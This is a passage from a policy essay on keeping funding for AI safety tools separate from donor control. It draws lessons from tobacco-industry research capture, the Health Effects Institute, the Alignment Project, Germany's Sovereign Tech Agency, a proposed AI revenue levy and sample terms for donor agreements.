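These companies' influence over safety standards is no better proven than Anthropic's. The United States has no law requiring safety tests for open-weight models, which suits Nvidia, but it has none for closed models either. Congress might have failed to act because of lobbying, because its members disagree, or because they think open models do more good than harm. People also disagree about which policy serves the public, since cheap models help researchers and small developers as well as chip sellers.

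The strongest evidence that Nvidia or Microsoft had captured the setting of safety standards would be a testing requirement that officials judged necessary and then dropped for open models at the companies' request. For Anthropic, it would be a requirement that officials kept at the company's request after their own tests had shown no safety benefit. Finding either would require access to drafts, meeting records and test results, most of which governments and companies keep private.

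## Which arrangements keep funding apart from control?

Outsiders can rarely prove capture afterwards, so it makes sense to limit a donor's influence before the money arrives. Five designs could do this for shared safety tools, and a fund can combine several.

| Design | Influence it blocks | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled money with an independent grants committee | A donor choosing projects that suit it | Staff, reviewers and slower decisions | Donors can make other grants without the committee, or stop paying |
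| Compulsory levy | A donor's threat to stop paying | A new law and someone to collect the money | Companies lobby over the rate and over who spends it |
| Matched public funding | Industry control of the budget and the board | Taxpayers pay half | The government can cut its half |
| Publicly built tools | Company control of the code and priorities | Taxpayers pay for everything | Ministers set the priorities |
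| Tools that accept any developer's policy | The maker's definitions of harm | More computing power, and work for the developer | No effect on who plans or maintains the tool |

### How tobacco lawyers bypassed a committee

American cigarette companies founded a research body in 1954 that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. It had a scientific advisory board of outside experts, and industry officials long maintained that it awarded grants on scientific merit.

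But files from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson showed that top lawyers from the major cigarette firms made "special project" grants to scores of scientists and research organisations during the 1970s and 1980s without going through the board (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Ernest Pepples, wrote in a 1978 memo that one purpose was to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry in court or before legislators. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study in the medical journal JAMA, used these and related documents to examine how lawyers helped select the research.

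The board's scientists may have judged every proposal they saw honestly, but the lawyers never consulted them on the special projects. A company that gives money to an independent AI safety fund can likewise pay friendlier researchers directly, so outsiders need to know about all its grants in the field.

Even a well-chosen grant can serve the donor. According to Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence*, the tobacco industry's research bodies also paid for "distraction" research on subjects such as air pollution, which drew attention away from smoking. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reports that scientists who defended taking the industry's money saw no problem if it paid for good, peer-reviewed work without conditions. Critics replied that the industry could use even independent researchers to suggest that the dangers of smoking were still in doubt.

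A company that sells closed AI models could do something similar by paying for excellent studies of how people misuse open ones, and Nvidia could pay for equally good studies of failures in closed ones. A grants committee can prevent this only if it also chooses the topics. The danger is greater for research and evaluations than for tools, because tools are easier to check. Anyone can test whether a donated filter recognises threats in German, while establishing the harms of smoking took decades of research.

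### The Health Effects Institute

A dispute between American carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) led to a sturdier arrangement. From 1977, the Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. Greenbaum (2022) calls the result "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. In 1980 the two sides set up the Health Effects Institute in Boston to produce research that both could trust. The EPA typically paid half of the institute's budget, and in 2000 the other half came from 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines.

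The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors have to agree on the members of the institute's board. They can suggest priorities for its five-year research plan, but they have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing studies. The board appoints a research committee, which selects all studies by competition, and a separate review committee, which checks all the results. The institute publishes every result, whether or not it shows harm, along with the reviewers' commentary. It takes no position on policy, because the board worries that if it took one, people would read later findings as a defence of it. This account comes from Greenbaum, who ran the institute, but outsiders can see how the rules worked in one well-documented case.

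In 1997 the EPA introduced limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, based partly on two studies. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a difference of 17%. Critics thought the researchers might not have allowed properly for smoking or lack of exercise. Some demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

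Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the institute to organise a reanalysis. The institute's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Industry and other interested parties could advise on which questions to examine. The team received the confidential data, so it could check the work without making anyone's health records public.

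In the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), the team first audited a sample of the original data and repeated the calculations. It reports the results as relative risks, where 1.26 means a death rate 26% higher.

| | Original study | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Six Cities Study | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society study | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The team then tried other statistical models and added factors such as marital status, lung function and income. Most changes made little difference. But when the team allowed for the fall in pollution during the Six Cities Study, the link between particles and deaths became much weaker, though it remained statistically significant. In the larger study, the link also weakened when the team included another pollutant, sulphur dioxide. The reviewers added their own cautions, including the limits of studying only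 six cities.

So an organisation that got half its money from the motor industry confirmed research that the EPA had used to regulate pollution. The institute's private sponsors did not review the report before publication. This is good evidence that they couldn't block an unwelcome result, but weaker evidence of independence from the EPA, which had reason to welcome the main finding. Carmakers may also have had less to lose than others. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* notes that the findings would prove costly to fossil-fuel power plants. It also describes attacks on the original study for using "secret science", so the reanalysis didn't persuade everyone.

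An outside team, chosen by competition, could do a similar review of MLCommons' secret safety test. It could examine the official prompts and the private scorer, repeat a sample of the grading and publish its findings. The team could also check private safety tests that companies run on their own models, if the companies gave it access.

The institute's method is slow, however. In 1986, six years after it was founded, it had completed four projects and had 49 under way at an estimated cost of $15 million, according to *Air Quality Standards*, a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The reanalysis took about two years, and a developer might replace a safety classifier twice in that time. A fund for AI tools would need quicker reviews, perhaps with a short first report and a longer one later.

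### What matching does to bargaining power

The public half of the Health Effects Institute's budget is fairly small. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018) lists the grant for 2015 to 2020 as $25 million, or about $5 million a year.

A government matching rule can increase each company's bargaining power over a fund. Suppose five companies each give $1 million a year and a government matches every dollar, for a total of $10 million. If one company leaves, the fund loses $2 million, because the government's share falls too. If the government had promised a fixed $5 million instead, the fund would lose only $1 million, so the matching rule doubles that company's bargaining power.

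The board's composition matters at least as much as the money. Because carmakers and the EPA had opposing interests and each could veto board members, neither could fill the board with allies. Five companies that sell closed models could agree on friendly candidates. Vetoes would work better in a fund that included Anthropic, Nvidia and a public body, because Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about open weights. But the two companies might still join forces against, say, a study that made both look careless.

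Governments can also be unreliable partners. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reported on the 2025 breakup of the EPA's research office, which had published the fact sheet about the partnership. The partnership seems to have survived, since the Health Effects Institute's leaders still thanked sponsors in government and industry in the *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). But a government that dislikes the findings can do as much damage as a company that leaves, and it pays a much larger share than any one company.

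### The Alignment Project

The closest AI counterpart is the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which built Inspect. It pays for work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and on ways to control systems that don't. The fund opened in July 2025 with about £15 million. Its backers included British and Canadian public bodies, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several other funders joined later, bringing the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. The announcement doesn't list the other donors' contributions, so the split between public and company money is unclear.

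AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The fund paid for 60, or about one in thirteen of all applications. Most grants were between £50,000 and £1 million.

The UK AI Security Institute's selection process has some good protections. *How to apply* (2025) lists five criteria, including whether a project is relevant, feasible and new. Each shortlisted team gets an expert, called a research sponsor, who helps improve the proposal. Sponsors can't sit on the panel that assesses the final version, because they might favour the teams they helped.

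However, the donors keep more power than the Health Effects Institute's donors do. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms for the grants it pays. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that any limits on publication will depend on the funder and the project. A donor could therefore favour research that suits its interests, or ask for a say over what the researchers publish, without breaking the fund's rules.

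OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only pays for more of the projects that had already passed review. This is plausible, since OpenAI joined after experts had assessed the proposals, and another organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer its grant. AISI could settle the question by publishing which funders scored and paid for each project, and any special terms.

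The expert advisers who guide the fund's research focus also have ties to the industry. The UK AI Security Institute lists one of them, Zico Kolter, as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University without mentioning that he joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Experts in a small field often have such ties, and Kolter may have had no part in choosing grants, but his entry should still mention the board seat.

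Open-source developers can't count on being able to use the work that the Alignment Project funds. Researchers own their results and give the project a licence to use them, but the published rules don't require an open licence. The fund's future is also uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promised a second round for summer 2026, but by August it said on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year. AISI still expected to offer other academic grants.

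### Tools that the public pays for

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency uses government money to pay people who maintain open-source software. It gave €1 million to GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, in 2023 and €686,400 to FreeBSD in 2024. The agency can support a project without any company's approval.

According to the Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Fund*, projects must be widely used, important to society and short of other funding. Applicants must show that they know the software well or have its maintainer's support. All code must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Agency staff assess the applications, then consult outside experts before the final choice.

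The requirement that a project be short of money is especially useful because it directs public money to projects that companies don't fund. Nvidia's scanner garak would probably not qualify, because Nvidia already pays people to maintain it, but a neglected library that many safety tools depend on might.

But the agency doesn't pay for prototypes or, at present, for applications aimed at end users, so it would be unlikely to support a new classifier for Igbo or the tenants' charity's chatbot. Small projects also face a minimum of €50,000, though the Sovereign Tech Fund's earlier minimum was €150,000. Approval normally takes about six months, but in 2025 it could take several months longer because the German parliament had not passed a budget before the election.

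A government can also build a tool itself, as Britain did with Inspect. This gives ministers, rather than companies, direct control over the plans. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Developers who wanted government-made tests for biased answers had to look elsewhere. Inspect's code remained open, so others could write those tests for it if they found funding.

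### A levy on AI revenue

Donors can leave a fund whenever their promises run out, but a company can't opt out of a tax. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. A levy of 0.1% on that would raise $47 million a year:

$47,000,000,000 × 0.001 = $47,000,000

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| 0.1% levy on Anthropic alone | $47 million a year |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) |
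| March 2026 grants for open-source security | $12.5 million, once |
| AI Safety Fund | Just over $10 million since October 2023 |
| ROOST | About $7 million a year |

If a skilled engineer costs $200,000 a year, $47 million would pay for 235 of them, far more than the three that Arcadia Impact wanted for Inspect Evals. The levy would cost Anthropic ten cents for every $100 it earned, and if it raised prices to cover this, its customers would hardly notice the increase.

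The actual yield would differ somewhat. Companies usually calculate annualised revenue by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, whereas a tax authority would use the revenue actually earned over a year. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, that figure would be lower at first. A country could also tax only those sales within its reach. If a tenth of Anthropic's sales were in Britain, a British levy would raise $4.7 million.

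Lawmakers would have to decide which revenue a levy should cover. A levy on sales of model access would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI but not to Nvidia's chip sales. It might also raise little from Meta, which may use its models mainly to improve products that earn money from advertising. Including sales of chips and computing would spread the cost more fairly between companies that profit from closed models and those that profit from open ones. A revenue threshold could exempt start-ups and small groups that release open-weight models for free.

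Britain's gambling levy is one way to collect and spend industry money. Betting companies used to donate voluntarily, mostly to the charity GambleAware, and some gave as little as £1 a year. Since April 2025 they have had to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. The industry's regulator, the Gambling Commission, collects the money. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. The national research funder, UK Research and Innovation, manages the research share. It is too soon to know whether the research has become more independent, but a betting company can no longer punish a researcher by withholding its donation.

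An AI levy could follow the same pattern, with the tax authority collecting it and a separate committee choosing the projects. If the companies' trade association spent the money instead, the companies would regain most of the control that the levy was meant to remove. A finance minister short of money could spend the levy on something else if it went into the government's general budget. The law could prevent this by reserving the money for safety tools and appointing committee members for fixed terms.

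Companies would still lobby over the levy's rate, its exemptions and the committee's members. They might also cut their voluntary donations, or argue that they had already paid for safety and needed no further rules. The levy could also harm small projects if the committee gave most of the money to large organisations that are good at applying for grants.

### Can foundations do the job instead?

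Foundations need no new law and can act quickly. They can also pay for things that no company wants, and they bought the software that became ROOST's Coop. But foundations that support AI safety increasingly depend on fortunes made in AI.

Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares on the stock market as planned (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, September 2026). That would be nearly a thousand times the yield of the levy on Anthropic, but it covers giving to all causes. The figure is a forecast from his organisation's own model, and nobody has promised the money.

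Coefficient Giving funds much of Redwood Research's work, including with a $36 million grant. Redwood helped examine OpenAI's models after the Hugging Face intrusion. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much investors think those companies are worth.

Some of the field's main donors have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who contributed to the AI Safety Fund, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, a founding partner of ROOST, also took part, as did Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving. They may have since sold or given away their shares, and people worried about AI had a reason to back a company that promised to be careful. But a researcher who depends on these donors could reasonably hesitate to publish something that would damage Anthropic.

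The money could also shrink when it is most useful. A foundation that has $1 billion and spends 5% of its wealth each year has a budget of $50 million. If $800 million of that wealth is in shares of AI companies and the shares lose half their value, the foundation has $600 million left and spends $30 million. The AI companies would probably cut their own donations, and perhaps their safety staff, at the same time.

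A foundation can reduce this risk by selling its AI shares or by paying for several years of work in advance. Foundations with older fortunes, such as the Knight Foundation, whose money came from newspapers, don't have the same conflict. Projects would be safest with a mixture of these donors and public money.

### Leaving the definition of harm to developers

An independent committee could still fund a classifier that imposes its maker's definition of harm on every developer who uses it. Tools such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral let the developers who use them define harm, even if a single company paid for the whole tool.

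Developers who write their own safety policy may need more computing power and lose some accuracy, and they have to write the policy well. If they all use different categories, their results are hard to compare, though they could reduce this problem by publishing how their categories correspond to a common list such as MLCommons'.

The classifier may also still reflect its maker's views because of how it was trained. The tenants' charity could check this by running fifty of its chatbot's answers about eviction through the classifier twice, once under a policy that permits legal advice and once under a policy that forbids it. If the results were the same both times, the charity's policy would not be affecting them.

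Tools that let people write their own policies don't limit a donor's other powers. For example, OpenAI can stop improving gpt-oss-safeguard no matter what policies people write for it. Projects that depend on a company's money therefore also need rules about that money.

### What a small project can ask of a donor

Suppose a company that sells AI models offers $100,000 to three volunteers who maintain a filter for Igbo. They can't set up a grants committee or pass a levy, but they can ask for a two-page agreement with these terms:

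- **Disclosure.** Both sides publish the amount, how much of it is cash or credits, and all the conditions.
- **Technical decisions.** The company may suggest work, but the maintainers decide which changes to accept. Anyone the company employs stays out of decisions about its own products or its competitors'.
- **Publication.** The maintainers can publish test results without approval, including bad results for the company's models. The company can ask for a short delay, such as 30 days, to fix a security flaw.
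- **Ownership.** The code and any data that can safely be public have an open licence. The project keeps its name, its accounts and control of its website.
- **Payment.** The company pays each instalment in advance and can withhold the next one only if the volunteers haven't done the agreed work. It gives six months' notice before ending its support.

The volunteers should agree to account for the money and report on their work, since a donor is entitled to know how they spent it. Payment in advance matters more to them than to a university. The Alignment Project normally pays monthly in arrears, and three volunteers may not have the savings to work for a month before being paid.

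Open-source developers could also aim to get no more than a third of their money from any one company, but their first donor would put them over that limit. The limit makes more sense after two or three years. Until then, a nonprofit that manages money for open-source projects could hold the grant, so that the company would at least no longer control the money once it had paid.

A company may refuse some of these terms, and volunteers who need the money have little power to insist. They should prioritise the freedom to publish, which lets them tell users if the company later treats them badly, and the open licence, which lets anyone continue developing the code.
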